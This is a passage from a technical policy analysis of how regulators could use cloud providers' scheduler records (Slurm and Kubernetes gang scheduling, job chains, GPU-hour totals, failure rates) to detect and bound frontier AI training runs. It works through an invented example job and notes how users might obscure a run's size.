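Even when a provider holds a job record, its contract with the customer or privacy law may limit how it can use that record. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically have policies on how long they keep different kinds of records and how they protect them. Providers already share some records with other companies, for example to prevent fraud, and with governments that make legally enforceable requests. A provider can't supply the requested data if it never collected it or has already deleted it.

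Billing records probably last longest, because companies need them for their accounts. Detailed power and network readings take up more storage and stop being useful for operations sooner, so a provider might delete the earliest ones before a long run ends. Under the record-keeping law that Heim and colleagues favour, regulators could get general usage data on request, while more detailed data would stay confidential unless an enforcement case required it.

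Using old data for a new purpose can also cause legal problems. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Most data about a training cluster concerns machines, but user names and IP addresses can identify people. Business secrets are a separate concern. Heim and colleagues warn that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data, and they say a provider would have to explain clearly in its terms of service how it collected and analysed performance counters.

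Some providers offer *confidential computing*, which is meant to make it technically impossible for them to see what a customer's program is doing. They still need to count chip-hours to bill the customer. Heim and Egan therefore wanted oversight to rely on chip-hours and the type of cluster, with warnings when a customer reached, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of a legal threshold. They argued that this would not sacrifice privacy because providers already collect the data. That reason seems insufficient, because a customer who lets its provider count chip-hours for billing has not agreed to let a government see them, and competitors would pay well to know the size and timing of a frontier training run.

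Each provider also sees only its own part of a customer's computing. Heim and Egan suggest that providers use *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. A provider could then learn that a customer near the threshold was also a heavy user of another cloud. Heim and colleagues think it would be hard to evade a threshold by splitting a run, since a next-generation model might need more than ten providers. Their estimate assumes a run about ten times the threshold, and two providers would be enough for a run only slightly above it.

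### What the law asks of providers

The US government once planned to make US cloud providers report when foreign customers trained large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. Heim and Egan explain that Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose the rules. The order's initial definition of such models covered every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

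The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that January that US cloud providers be required to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, providers and their foreign resellers would also have had to report known instances of foreign customers training the models in question. The word "known" could have greatly limited this reporting, because a provider that had rented out bare machines for six months might not have known of any training run.

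The department appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The identity-checking company VOVE ID was still waiting for a final version when it published *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* in 2026. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction to require reports on training, but not the basis for the identity checks, which also rested on Executive Order 13984 of 2021.

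The AI laws that use computation thresholds do not fill the gap. California's and New York's place duties on developers, and in the EU's AI Act "provider" means the company that supplies an AI system or model, not the cloud company that supplies the computing. The EU does collect some information from data centres for environmental reasons, and Heim and colleagues mention a directive under which operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use and data traffic, among other things. These are totals for a whole site, so they do not show what any one customer did.

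The US Bureau of Industry and Security's export control rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, the bureau had held that its export rules did not cover providing cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under those opinions, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not have bought without a licence.

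The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

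Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. A chip's score on this measure is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 would reach the threshold. Job 730412 used more than twenty times as many GPUs.

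A provider can largely apply this test using its contracts and ownership checks. The threshold is based on capacity, so 760 chips count the same whether they train a model or sit idle, and the bureau's summary of the rule mentions no duty to record jobs. However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. A data centre that relies on this exemption may need evidence of what its customer's machines are doing, which neither a rental agreement nor an ownership check can provide.

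## Allocating thousands of accelerators at once

A data centre that had to show what a customer's machines were doing might begin with how each job started. A synchronous training job needs all its machines at once, whereas much other computing work can start on whatever machines are free and add more later. The scheduler therefore has to start all 2,048 nodes of a job like 730412 together or leave the job in the queue. This is usually called *gang scheduling*, and it leaves traces in the records of both Slurm and Kubernetes.

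### Two meanings of gang scheduling

The idea is older than AI clusters and was first applied to time-sharing. In the early 1980s the computer scientist John Ousterhout studied parallel programs that had to take turns on the same processors. If half of a program's processes run while the other half wait, the running ones soon stall because they need replies from the waiting ones. When the turns change, the other half may stall for the same reason. Ousterhout proposed *coscheduling*, which runs all of a program's processes at the same time.

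Slurm's manual still uses "gang scheduling" in this sense. According to Slurm's *Gang Scheduling*, an operator can let several jobs take turns on the same nodes, with each turn lasting 30 seconds by default. In one example, two jobs each require all five nodes of a small cluster, and Slurm suspends one while the other runs. Suspended jobs stay in memory, so all the jobs sharing a node must fit in its memory at once. This works poorly for large-scale training because a single job tends to fill most of the accelerators' memory.

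People who write about AI clusters usually use "gang scheduling" to mean only that a job waits until it can get all its nodes at once. Kokolis and colleagues use the term this way for Meta's clusters, even though those clusters run Slurm. In Slurm, the `GANG` setting turns on time-sharing between jobs, so an investigator who found it in a configuration file would learn nothing about training from it.

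### The deadlock that gang scheduling prevents

Suppose two jobs each need 600 GPUs on a cluster of 1,000, and the scheduler assigns GPUs a few at a time, alternating between the jobs. Each job ends up with 500 GPUs and needs another 100. Neither can start, so neither will finish and release its GPUs, and the whole cluster sits idle until somebody intervenes. A scheduler that allocates all of a job's GPUs at once would give 600 to one job and none to the other, leaving 400 available for smaller jobs.

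Partial placement can cause problems even without a complete deadlock. *KEP-4671*, the design document for gang scheduling in Kubernetes, points out that workers placed early occupy expensive hardware while they wait for the others. The program may also crash if its messages go unanswered for too long.

### How Slurm makes room for a large job

Slurm avoids the deadlock by default because it does not start a job until it can allocate at least the minimum number of nodes the user requested. Gathering 2,048 free nodes on a busy cluster is harder, because smaller jobs can take each node as soon as it becomes free.

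Priority gives large jobs some protection. Slurm's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* explains that when the main scheduling routine reaches a job that cannot start, it starts nothing behind that job in the same partition (a division of the cluster with its own queue). This keeps smaller jobs off the nodes that a large one needs, but it can leave many nodes idle. Suppose a user submitted job 730412 at 09:12 to a cluster with 2,100 nodes, and 600 of them were busy until 14:30 that day. The other 1,500 would have stood idle for more than five hours, wasting about 63,000 GPU-hours.

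*Backfill* reduces this waste by letting smaller jobs use the gap. Slurm estimates when the large job can start, based on the time limits of the running jobs, and reserves nodes for it from that time. It then starts a lower-priority job only if this will not delay any job ahead of it. In the example, a 400-node job with a three-hour limit could start at 10:00 because it would end by 13:00. With a six-hour limit, it would have to wait because it might still be running at 14:30. A 50-node job could run for days because the large job leaves 52 nodes unused.

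This planning works well only if users set reasonably accurate time limits. It also depends on how far ahead Slurm looks, which is one day by default. If the nodes for a large job will not be free for three days, Slurm may not be able to plan its start, and small jobs could keep taking the nodes. The guide advises operators to set Slurm to look at least as far ahead as the longest job they allow, which on Meta's clusters would mean seven days. Administrators can also set nodes aside in a named reservation, and Slurm stores the reservation's name in the record of any job that used it.

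Preemption is quicker because Slurm does not have to wait for other jobs to finish. It is off by default, according to Slurm's *Preemption*. If operators switch it on, they can have Slurm cancel lower-priority jobs, return them to the queue or suspend them. Slurm goes through a list of jobs it may stop, simulates removing each in turn, and checks each time whether the waiting job would fit. It then reorders the list and tries again, in case stopping fewer jobs would be enough. If a waiting job needs eight nodes and the candidates hold two, four and eight, the first pass would remove all three jobs, but the second would remove only the eight-node one.

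On Meta's clusters, Slurm can preempt a job after it has run for two hours. Large jobs there tend to have high priority and start quickly by preempting small ones, and 10 percent of the jobs on the larger cluster ended in preemption. Kokolis and colleagues found that training efforts with more than 1,024 GPUs on that cluster had shorter waits than average, so time in the queue is a poor guide to a job's size.

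Preemption may also leave evidence of a large job in the records of other jobs. If Slurm stopped a hundred small jobs to make room for a large one, their records should show the state PREEMPTED, end times shortly before the large job began, and nodes that the large job then occupied. If somebody deleted the large job's record, the remaining records would show a hundred jobs stopped and nothing running in their place.

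### Gang scheduling in Kubernetes

Kubernetes originally placed each Pod separately. This is reasonable for online services, because a website can still answer visitors with 90 of its 100 Pods running. A synchronous training job, however, can make no progress until all its Pods are running, and two partly placed jobs can deadlock in the way described above.

Developers first dealt with this through add-ons. The Kubernetes project counts at least four earlier implementations of gang scheduling outside its own scheduler. Volcano is a separate scheduler for batch work, while Kueue holds whole jobs back until capacity is available. Both will continue to provide queues and fair sharing between teams, which the project does not plan to add to its own scheduler as part of this work. On a cluster that uses an add-on, the traces gang scheduling leaves depend on which one the operator installed.

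Kubernetes added its own gang scheduling as an experimental feature in version 1.35, in December 2025. The user sets `minCount`, the minimum number of Pods that must be able to run together. The scheduler waits until that many Pods exist, then looks for a node for each one, but it does not launch any of them until it has found enough nodes for the group. If it has not succeeded after five minutes, it returns all the Pods to the queue and releases the nodes it was holding. The two 600-GPU jobs would then deadlock for five minutes instead of permanently, though they might collide again at the next attempt. According to the design document, the first version did not solve this problem.

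Since version 1.36, the Kubernetes scheduler has evaluated the whole group in one operation. It takes a single snapshot of the cluster, looks for places for all the Pods, and launches none if it can't place the minimum. This method should find a placement whenever one exists if the Pods are identical, as the workers in a training job often are, and don't depend on one another's location. It may miss one if the Pods differ. If the group doesn't fit, the scheduler can now search the whole cluster for lower-priority Pods to stop, whereas the older method searched one node at a time. Version 1.36 also moved the group's live state into the separate PodGroup object.

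Kubernetes 1.37, released in September 2026, promoted gang scheduling to beta, the last stage before a stable release, and began to queue each group as a single item. It also lets users change the minimum after a group has started. The developers had hoped to make gang scheduling stable in version 1.38, but in November they postponed this to 1.39. Operators still have to switch it on, so the absence of a PodGroup is weak evidence that a job was not a gang.

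A PodGroup can also mean different things in different versions. With the relevant settings on, Kubernetes 1.36 automatically made a Job a gang if the Job had more than one Pod, gave each Pod a fixed number and ran all its Pods at once. In 1.37, the user has to request a gang in the Job's description; otherwise Kubernetes places the Pods in the ordinary way. An investigator comparing records from before and after an upgrade might see the number of gangs fall even though the work had not changed.

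### What a gang leaves in the records

The two systems record the start of a large job as follows:

| Trace | Slurm | Kubernetes 1.37 with gang scheduling on |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an all-or-nothing start | None, because this is the default | `gang` policy |
| Minimum size | `ReqNodes`, `ReqTRES` | `minCount` |
| Common start | One `Start` time for the whole allocation | Time when the condition `PodGroupInitiallyScheduled` became true |
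| Time in the queue | `Planned` | Time between the PodGroup's creation and its common start |
| Placement in the network | `SegmentSize`, `Exclusive` and the node names | Topology constraint, such as a single rack |

SchedMD defines `Planned` as the time from when a job becomes eligible to run until it starts or is cancelled. This would be about five hours and 17 minutes for job 730412's first attempt and just under seven minutes for its second.

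In Kubernetes 1.36, the condition was called `PodGroupScheduled`, as in the example above. Once it becomes true, it never changes back, even if Pods later fail or the scheduler evicts them. So it is good evidence of when a gang first started, but it doesn't show whether the gang is still running.

The declared minimum is easier to manipulate. The user behind job 730412 could set `minCount` to 1 and have the training program wait for the missing workers. Kubernetes would then record a gang with a minimum of one, although 2,048 Pods belonged to it. The user could also not request a gang at all. Either choice brings back the risk of deadlock, but that risk is small for a developer running one large job on a whole rented cluster. The number of Pods that ran at the same time is better evidence than the declared minimum.

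Topology constraints can help show that a job is not large. To speed up communication, users may require a job's Pods to be in the same rack or the same part of a data centre. On Meta's clusters, a rack holds two servers and ten racks share one section of the network, so a job with 4,000 GPUs would need at least 25 sections. A job there whose Pods must all share one rack therefore can't be that large, but a job whose Pods only have to share a data centre could be.

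### Job sizes on two Meta clusters

The study by Kokolis and colleagues gives some idea of how much it helps to know that a job was gang-scheduled, because it covers everything that Meta's researchers ran on the two clusters over 11 months. The larger cluster is used for many kinds of machine learning, including training some prominent language models. The smaller one has about 8,000 GPUs and is used mainly for computer vision research. Both use NVIDIA A100 GPUs, with a limit on how many each project can use. Users submitted an average of 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller one, and both were more than 80 percent full.

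More than 90 percent of the 4 million jobs used fewer than eight GPUs, the number in one server, and together they used less than 10 percent of the GPU time. On the larger cluster, over 40 percent of jobs used just one GPU, for development or model testing. Jobs with at least 256 GPUs accounted for 66 percent of GPU time on the larger cluster and 52 percent on the smaller one.

A job on one server does not need several nodes to start together. If an investigator kept only the jobs that need this, up to 400,000 would remain, or about 1,200 a day. That is a large reduction, but it leaves far too many jobs to examine individually, and most would be far smaller than a frontier training run.

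A size threshold narrows the list much further. Jobs with 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1 percent of all jobs, or at most 40,000. There must have been far fewer unless most of them ended within minutes, because they used only 12 percent of the GPU resources. If that share applies to both clusters, it comes to at most about 18 million GPU-hours. A single 4,000-GPU job would use that up in 4,500 hours, so the running times of all the jobs of this size add up to at most about six months.

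Even these jobs were too small to reach the compute threshold in California's AI law. Suppose each of the 4,000 chips sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, which is more than an A100 can do. In seven days, the longest that Meta allowed, the job would perform about $10^{24}$ operations, one hundredth of the threshold. A training run would need many such jobs, or much larger ones, to reach it.

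The distribution would probably look different at a company that had built a cluster for one model, where a single job might hold nearly all the nodes and be easy to find. Kokolis and colleagues stress that the work on their research clusters was more varied than on clusters devoted to large language models. Size can still pick out the largest jobs in their data, which is a fairly demanding test because of that variety, but it doesn't indicate what those jobs were for. More than half the GPU time on the vision cluster went to jobs with at least 256 GPUs, so many of the large jobs there were probably for work on images.

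### Inference in gangs

Gang scheduling is an imperfect sign of training because some inference also needs it. When a model fits on one server, inference does not need gang scheduling, because each copy answers requests independently and the operator can add copies to meet demand. But some models are now so large that each copy has to be spread over several nodes. The copy cannot answer requests until all its parts are running, so its nodes must be allocated together, for the same reason as those of a training job.

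Kubernetes' developers designed the new feature for both training and inference. They list six kinds of workload that should be able to use gangs, among them the ordinary Job and TrainJob, and note that people use all of them for training and inference, so even a TrainJob may not be a training run. Another of the six, LeaderWorkerSet, runs copies of a program that each consist of one leading Pod and several workers. One use the developers give for it is *disaggregated inference*, in which one set of machines processes the user's prompt and another generates the answer.

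The size of each gang is more informative. Suppose a company serves 512 copies of a model, each of which needs four nodes. The service occupies 2,048 nodes and 16,384 GPUs, the same as job 730412. However, Kubernetes creates a separate PodGroup for each copy in a LeaderWorkerSet and can start each one independently. The records would contain 512 gangs with a minimum of four Pods each, whereas the training job had one gang with a minimum of 2,048. Serving more customers would add gangs without making them larger, because the size of a gang depends on how many nodes one copy of the model needs.

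A large training job sometimes appears as several smaller gangs instead of one huge one. The design document for Kubernetes describes a user whose large training job consists of several replicas, each with its own PodGroup, so that the user can see which replica is having trouble starting. If job 730412 consisted of 64 such groups with 32 nodes each, an investigator who looked at the groups one at a time might mistake them for 64 copies of a very large model serving customers.

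Version 1.37 has an experimental object, the CompositePodGroup, that joins several groups into a hierarchy and may help with this. If the user requires all 64 groups to start together, the object at the top of the hierarchy records that requirement, and the investigator can add up the Pods below it. An inference service can use the same object to link the machines that process prompts with those that generate answers, but it would seldom need to make hundreds of independent copies wait for one another. A training program that can continue without some of its groups also has less need for a common start, so its user might leave the groups separate.

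## Long runs made of many jobs

Scheduler records can also split a training run over time. A two-month run may appear as dozens of jobs with different ID numbers, sizes and names. An investigator has to link these jobs before adding up how much computing the model took.

### Why a run becomes many jobs

Operators limit how long a job may last so that other users get a turn and the scheduler can plan ahead. Under the seven-day limit on Meta's research clusters, a 54-day run would need at least eight jobs even if nothing went wrong. Small runs can hit a limit too. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model for about four days on a single node, in two-day segments. They counted a segment as completed if it reached its time limit and they resumed it, whereas Slurm would list it as TIMEOUT.

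Users can request time limits far below the maximum, so a TIMEOUT entry doesn't necessarily indicate a long run. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), an analysis of jobs on a GPU cluster, found that about a third ran until the limit their users requested. On Meta's larger research cluster, only 0.6 percent of jobs timed out.

Failures also end jobs, and a job that a team resubmits by hand gets a new number, unlike a requeued one. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), Shanghai AI Lab's study of the clusters behind the Acme trace, describes developers taking turns on call to restart interrupted pretraining. Some restarts followed a *loss spike*, a sudden and lasting rise in the model's errors, rather than a hardware failure. In those cases, the developers resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

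Most large models also go through several stages of training, and each may have its own jobs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides the pretraining of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into initial pretraining, training on longer texts, and *annealing*, a short final stage in which the adjustments to the model shrink to zero. Of the configurations Meta lists for this work, one uses 8,192 GPUs and the rest use 16,384.

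Counting only the largest stage can leave out much of a model's total GPU-hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives GPU-hours for seven steps in making one model. The main pretraining phase took about 25,000, and the smallest step, a final conversion to lower-precision numbers, took 8. The total is about 53,000, so the main phase accounts for less than half.

### How to join the jobs

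Kokolis and colleagues use the term *job run* for one or more scheduler jobs that belong to the same training task, possibly with different job numbers. They measure its length from when the first job could have started, so it includes time in the queue. To study actual job runs, they chose high-priority ones with at least 48 hours of training. They assumed that an infrastructure failure had interrupted every job that did not end as COMPLETED. This overstates the number of failures, since users also cancel healthy jobs or let them time out.

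The definition presupposes that somebody knows which training task each job served. An outsider who has only the scheduler's records could try to work it out as follows:

1. Retrieve all the records, including duplicates, and put attempts with the same job number together.
2. Select the large jobs that ran under one account, and sort them by start time.
3. Link each job to a later one that started after it ended. Two jobs that ran at the same time are unlikely to be successive parts of one run.
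4. If several jobs could come next, compare their size, their nodes, the gap before they started, and their names and commands.
5. Mark the doubtful links, and calculate the total both with and without them.

Slurm users can make it much easier to tell which jobs belong to the same run by declaring that one job must wait for another. *Applying Process Mining on Scientific Workflows* (2023) points out that if a user instead submits each job by hand after the previous one ends, Slurm treats the jobs as independent and only the user knows that they belong together. An investigator then has to rely on clues, all of which can mislead.

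One account may have several runs under way, so grouping jobs by account alone could merge them. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes the training of the AuroraGPT models at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where a program submits the next job in a chain whenever one crashes or runs out of time. In August 2026, two of these chains were training models with 20 billion parameters, one on 512 nodes and the other on 256.

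Size would separate the two Argonne chains, but a rule requiring equal sizes would also have split the Llama 3 run in two. Even a run that never grows may vary slightly in size because of spare machines. In one of Foreman's examples, a job holds 522 nodes but trains on 512.

Grouping jobs by account and size can still combine jobs that have little to do with each other. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) examines Slurm records from the French supercomputer Jean Zay. It groups jobs into a *burst* if the same user submitted them to the same partition within five minutes and they requested the same number of processor cores and GPUs. Fewer than 150 bursts, each with more than 100 jobs, accounted for 50 to 60 percent of all jobs. Many of these jobs were probably variations on an experiment, but a training chain submitted all at once, with each job waiting for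 the previous one, would look the same at submission. Start and end times can help distinguish the two, because only variations can run at the same time.

Shared nodes are weak evidence that two jobs belong to the same run when one job nearly fills the cluster. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a 63-node cluster with 60 nodes for training and three spares. Any two 60-node jobs on that cluster must share at least 57 nodes, whether or not they train the same model. On a much larger shared cluster, the scheduler might give two successive parts of a run entirely different nodes.

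The gap between jobs is most informative when software restarts them. Lablup studied 12 chains of automatic retries, with 73 attempts in total, and found a median gap of 11 minutes between attempts. The middle half of the gaps lasted 10 to 11 minutes. Gaps this regular are good evidence that one program was restarting the same work. People restart jobs less regularly. After network errors on Shanghai AI Lab's clusters, the median time to restart was about 7 minutes but the average was almost ten hours. Joining only jobs less than an hour apart would have missed the slow restarts, but allowing gaps of a day or more could join unrelated jobs.

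Job names help identify what a job is for when users have no reason to hide it. Shanghai AI Lab used names as one way to sort its jobs by type, and *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) did something similar with keywords on an academic cluster. But a team may use the same name for a quick test and the full run, or change the name with every new version. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) includes a sample Slurm script named `800M_model`, which suggests a model with 800 million parameters. The script requests two nodes for 20 minutes, which would be enough for a test but hardly for the full run.

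The following table continues the invented example of job 730412. It lists all the jobs that ran under `team-a` in October 2026 on its 2,100 rented nodes:

| Job | Name | Nodes | Start | End | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730412, first attempt | run7-b | 2,048 | 5 Oct, 14:30 | 7 Oct, 03:42 | NODE_FAIL |
| 730412, second attempt | run7-b | 2,048 | 7 Oct, 03:51 | 14 Oct, 03:51 | TIMEOUT |
| 731208 | run7-b | 2,048 | 14 Oct, 04:00 | 17 Oct, 12:00 | CANCELLED |
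| 731390 | run7-test | 64 | 17 Oct, 13:00 | 17 Oct, 14:00 | COMPLETED |
| 731402 | run7-c | 2,048 | 17 Oct, 16:00 | 24 Oct, 16:00 | TIMEOUT |
| 731977 | long-1 | 1,024 | 24 Oct, 18:00 | 29 Oct, 18:00 | COMPLETED |
| 731978 | long-2 | 1,024 | 24 Oct, 18:00 | 29 Oct, 18:00 | COMPLETED |

Job 731208 almost certainly continues 730412, because it has the same name and size and began nine minutes later. The next link is less certain, since the records don't show whether a job loaded a checkpoint. The team may have stopped the run to change the code, tested the change on 64 nodes, and resumed as `run7-c`. It could just as well have abandoned the model and started a new one.

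The two jobs at the bottom are even harder to classify. One might be a later stage of the run and the other an unrelated experiment, or the team might have continued from the same checkpoint in two different ways. The run used about 4.7 million GPU-hours if `run7-c` was a new model, 7.4 million if it was a continuation, and 9.4 million if the bottom two jobs were part of the run as well.

### Job lengths on real clusters

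The two Acme clusters, Seren (which ran Slurm) and Kalos (which ran Kubernetes), had a total of 4,704 A100 GPUs when Shanghai AI Lab studied them in 2023. The study covered 1.09 million jobs, about 684,000 of which used GPUs. The average GPU job requested 6.3 GPUs. The public version of the trace contains fewer jobs than the study covered.

The median GPU job lasted two minutes on both clusters. The lab found that the median job in older deep learning traces from Microsoft (2017), SenseTime (2020) and Alibaba (2020) lasted 1.7 to 7.2 times as long. Faster chips and larger allocations may explain part of the difference. The lab also cites the many short jobs involved in developing a language model and the roughly 40 percent of jobs that failed.

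The short jobs used very little of the computing:

| Type of work | Share of GPU jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on Kalos | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Evaluation on Kalos | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Pretraining on Seren | 0.9% | 69.5% |

Developers run many evaluation jobs on each new checkpoint to test the model's abilities. On the two clusters, these jobs typically used fewer than four GPUs, while pretraining jobs often used more than 100. Neither cluster served finished models to users, so these figures don't show how easily an investigator could tell pretraining from large-scale inference.

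Pretraining jobs lasted longest, but fewer than 5 percent of jobs ran for more than a day. The lab attributes the short run times to frequent failures during pretraining. An investigator who looked only for jobs lasting several weeks could therefore have missed almost all the training on these clusters.

The Acme study is now old, but few comparable traces have replaced it. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026), which reviewed studies of GPU clusters in November 2026, still used Acme as its example of clusters for developing language models. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) present a newer but smaller trace in *SAKURAONE*. They observed a Japanese project to build medical language models on 800 H100 GPUs. The project took existing models with about 70 billion parameters, pretrained them further, and then fine-tuned them.

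Most jobs were again small, but large jobs used most of the GPU time. Single-node jobs made up 76.9 percent of the total and used 1.8 percent of the GPU time, while jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3 percent and used 73.3 percent. However, 13.6 percent of the jobs on 17 to 32 nodes ran continuously for more than a week. These jobs had at most 256 GPUs, so they were less likely to fail than jobs with thousands of GPUs, and the cluster evidently did not have a seven-day limit on jobs.

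Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5 percent of the GPU time. According to Konishi and colleagues, developers often set the number of training steps higher than they expect to need, then cancel the job when the model stops improving. An investigator who treated cancelled jobs as abandoned work would have excluded most of the project's computing.

Job sizes also changed during the project. Jobs with 17 to 32 nodes were common from mid-January to early March 2025, and jobs with 3 to 16 nodes became more frequent from mid-February, probably as the team moved to fine-tuning. A drop in job size may therefore mark a new stage in the same model's development.

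The software on the Solar Open cluster managed work in *sessions*, which stay linked to a training state and its checkpoints. A session is therefore closer to a training run than an ordinary job is. Even so, Lablup counted 224 multi-node sessions in 73 days, or about three a day.

### An upper bound on computation

A rental agreement already gives a ceiling on computation, but a list of jobs gives a tighter one because it leaves out the time between jobs. If job $j$ held $N_j$ accelerators for $T_j$ seconds, and each accelerator can perform at most $P$ operations per second, the total number of operations $C$ satisfies

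$$C \le P \sum_j N_j T_j .$$

This bound applies to a training run only if the list includes every job in the run, so the list should include any job that may have been part of the run. In the example above, the bound would have to be based on the 9.4 million GPU-hours.

Llama 3 405B offers a way to check the method against a published total. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and described a 54-day period of the pretraining in detail. If all the GPUs were in use throughout, they provided

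$$16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24 \approx 21.2 \text{ million GPU-hours.}$$

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the upper bound for the 54 days is about $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

The actual figure must be lower, because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Meta reports that the useful training arithmetic reached 38 to 43 percent of the chips' peak, depending on the configuration. Despite 466 interruptions, the run spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. With 40 percent utilization and 90 percent uptime, the estimate is

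$$7.6 \times 10^{25} \times 0.40 \times 0.90 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{25} .$$

Meta reports $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for all of pretraining. This matches the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, since $6 \times 405$ billion parameters $\times\ 15.6$ trillion tokens is also about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$.

The 54 days can't cover the whole run. To complete Meta's total computation in that time with 90 percent uptime, the GPUs would have needed to sustain about 56 percent of their peak throughput, well above anything Meta reports. At 40 percent, the run would have taken about 75 days on 16,384 GPUs, and longer if part of it used 8,192. This fits Meta's description of the 54 days as a snapshot. An investigator with only that part of the log would have underestimated the amount of training by more than a quarter.

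The peak rate depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate. Konishi and colleagues used this higher peak to judge their training benchmarks, in which each GPU reached as many as 815 trillion operations per second. Meta's utilization figures are for 16-bit training, so the lower peak is right for Llama 3. Scheduler records don't normally include the number format, so a safe upper bound for an unknown job of the same size and length would have to assume the 8-bit peak. That bound would be $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is above California's legal threshold, while the 16-bit figure is below it.

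Utilization also varies too much to safely assume 40 percent. Foreman reports about 17 to 22 percent for AuroraGPT models with 20 billion parameters and 9 to 12 percent for those with 2 billion. At 9 percent, the same 54 days on H100s would have produced only about $6 \times 10^{24}$ useful training operations. The records can't be used to set a lower bound on useful training, because a job can hold its accelerators without using them.

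A developer's declared total may differ from the scheduler's for legitimate reasons. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs, but for one stage it counts all the time the cluster was allocated, including startup and recovery. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives about 5,400 GPU-hours for its main sets of models and about 11,400 for all the work behind the paper. A regulator comparing a declaration with the logs would first need to specify which jobs count.

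### How long published runs lasted

Some developers have published durations for their runs, though they don't all count the same stages:

| Model | Accelerators | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022) | About 1,000 A100s | 2 months | Foreman |
| BLOOM-176B (2022) | 384 A100s | 3.5 months | Foreman |
| GLM-130B (2022) | 768 A100s | 2 months | Foreman |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | More than 54 days | Meta |
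| Japanese medical models (2025) | Cluster of 800 H100s | December 2024 to March 2025, including fine-tuning | Konishi and colleagues |
| Solar Open 102B (2025) | 480 B200s | Several months, with logs for 73 days | Lablup |

The two most recent projects in the table used far fewer chips than Llama 3, so they are a poor guide to how long the largest runs take today. Duration is also a poor measure of computation unless the number of chips is known. BLOOM's training lasted about twice as long as the 54 days in the Llama 3 log, but it used 1.08 million GPU-hours, about a twentieth of what Llama 3 used in those 54 days, and ran on slower chips (A100s).

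## How often large training jobs fail and restart

Training runs that use thousands of chips for weeks are likely to be interrupted. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Counting restarts may not help an investigator identify frontier training, because most interruptions come from faulty hardware, which also breaks during other work, such as climate simulations. The count may reflect little more than how many nodes a job used.

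### From one node to thousands

Suppose every node fails at the same average rate of $r$ failures per day, and that one node's failure does not affect another's chances. In a job with $N$ nodes, failures then arrive at a rate of $Nr$ per day. If any of them stops the whole job, as in ordinary synchronous training, the mean time to failure is

$$\text{MTTF} = \frac{1}{N r}.$$

Kokolis and colleagues measured $r$ on Meta's two research clusters, using jobs with more than 128 GPUs. They counted the jobs that ended as NODE_FAIL, added those that ended as FAILED around the time of a critical health-check alarm, and divided by the total number of days that the jobs' nodes had been running. They found 6.50 failures per thousand node-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller one. At the higher rate, a single node would run for about five months between failures, while a job on 2,048 nodes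 would last

$$\frac{1}{2{,}048 \times 0.0065} \approx 0.075 \text{ days} \approx 1.8 \text{ hours.}$$

The formula gives these times for other sizes:

| GPUs | Nodes | Mean time to failure at 6.50 | Mean time to failure at 2.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 29 hours | 80 hours |
| 4,096 | 512 | 7.2 hours | 20 hours |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 1.8 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 131,072 | 16,384 | 14 minutes | 38 minutes |

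The last two rows are projections, since the largest jobs on these clusters used about 4,000 GPUs.

Kokolis and colleagues report a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs, but the formula gives 29 hours, even though they report that it agrees well with measured times for jobs with more than 32 GPUs. They also report around 10 hours for jobs with about 4,000 GPUs, which would mean that jobs four times as large ran longer before failing. The 7.9 hours roughly matches their figure for eight-GPU jobs (47.7 days, which scales to 8.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs), but that figure is less than a third of what the formula predicts for one node. The 7.9 hours may be an error, or one job that failed unusually often may have lowered the average for its size. For a typical 1,024-GPU job on that cluster, 29 hours seems the safer estimate.

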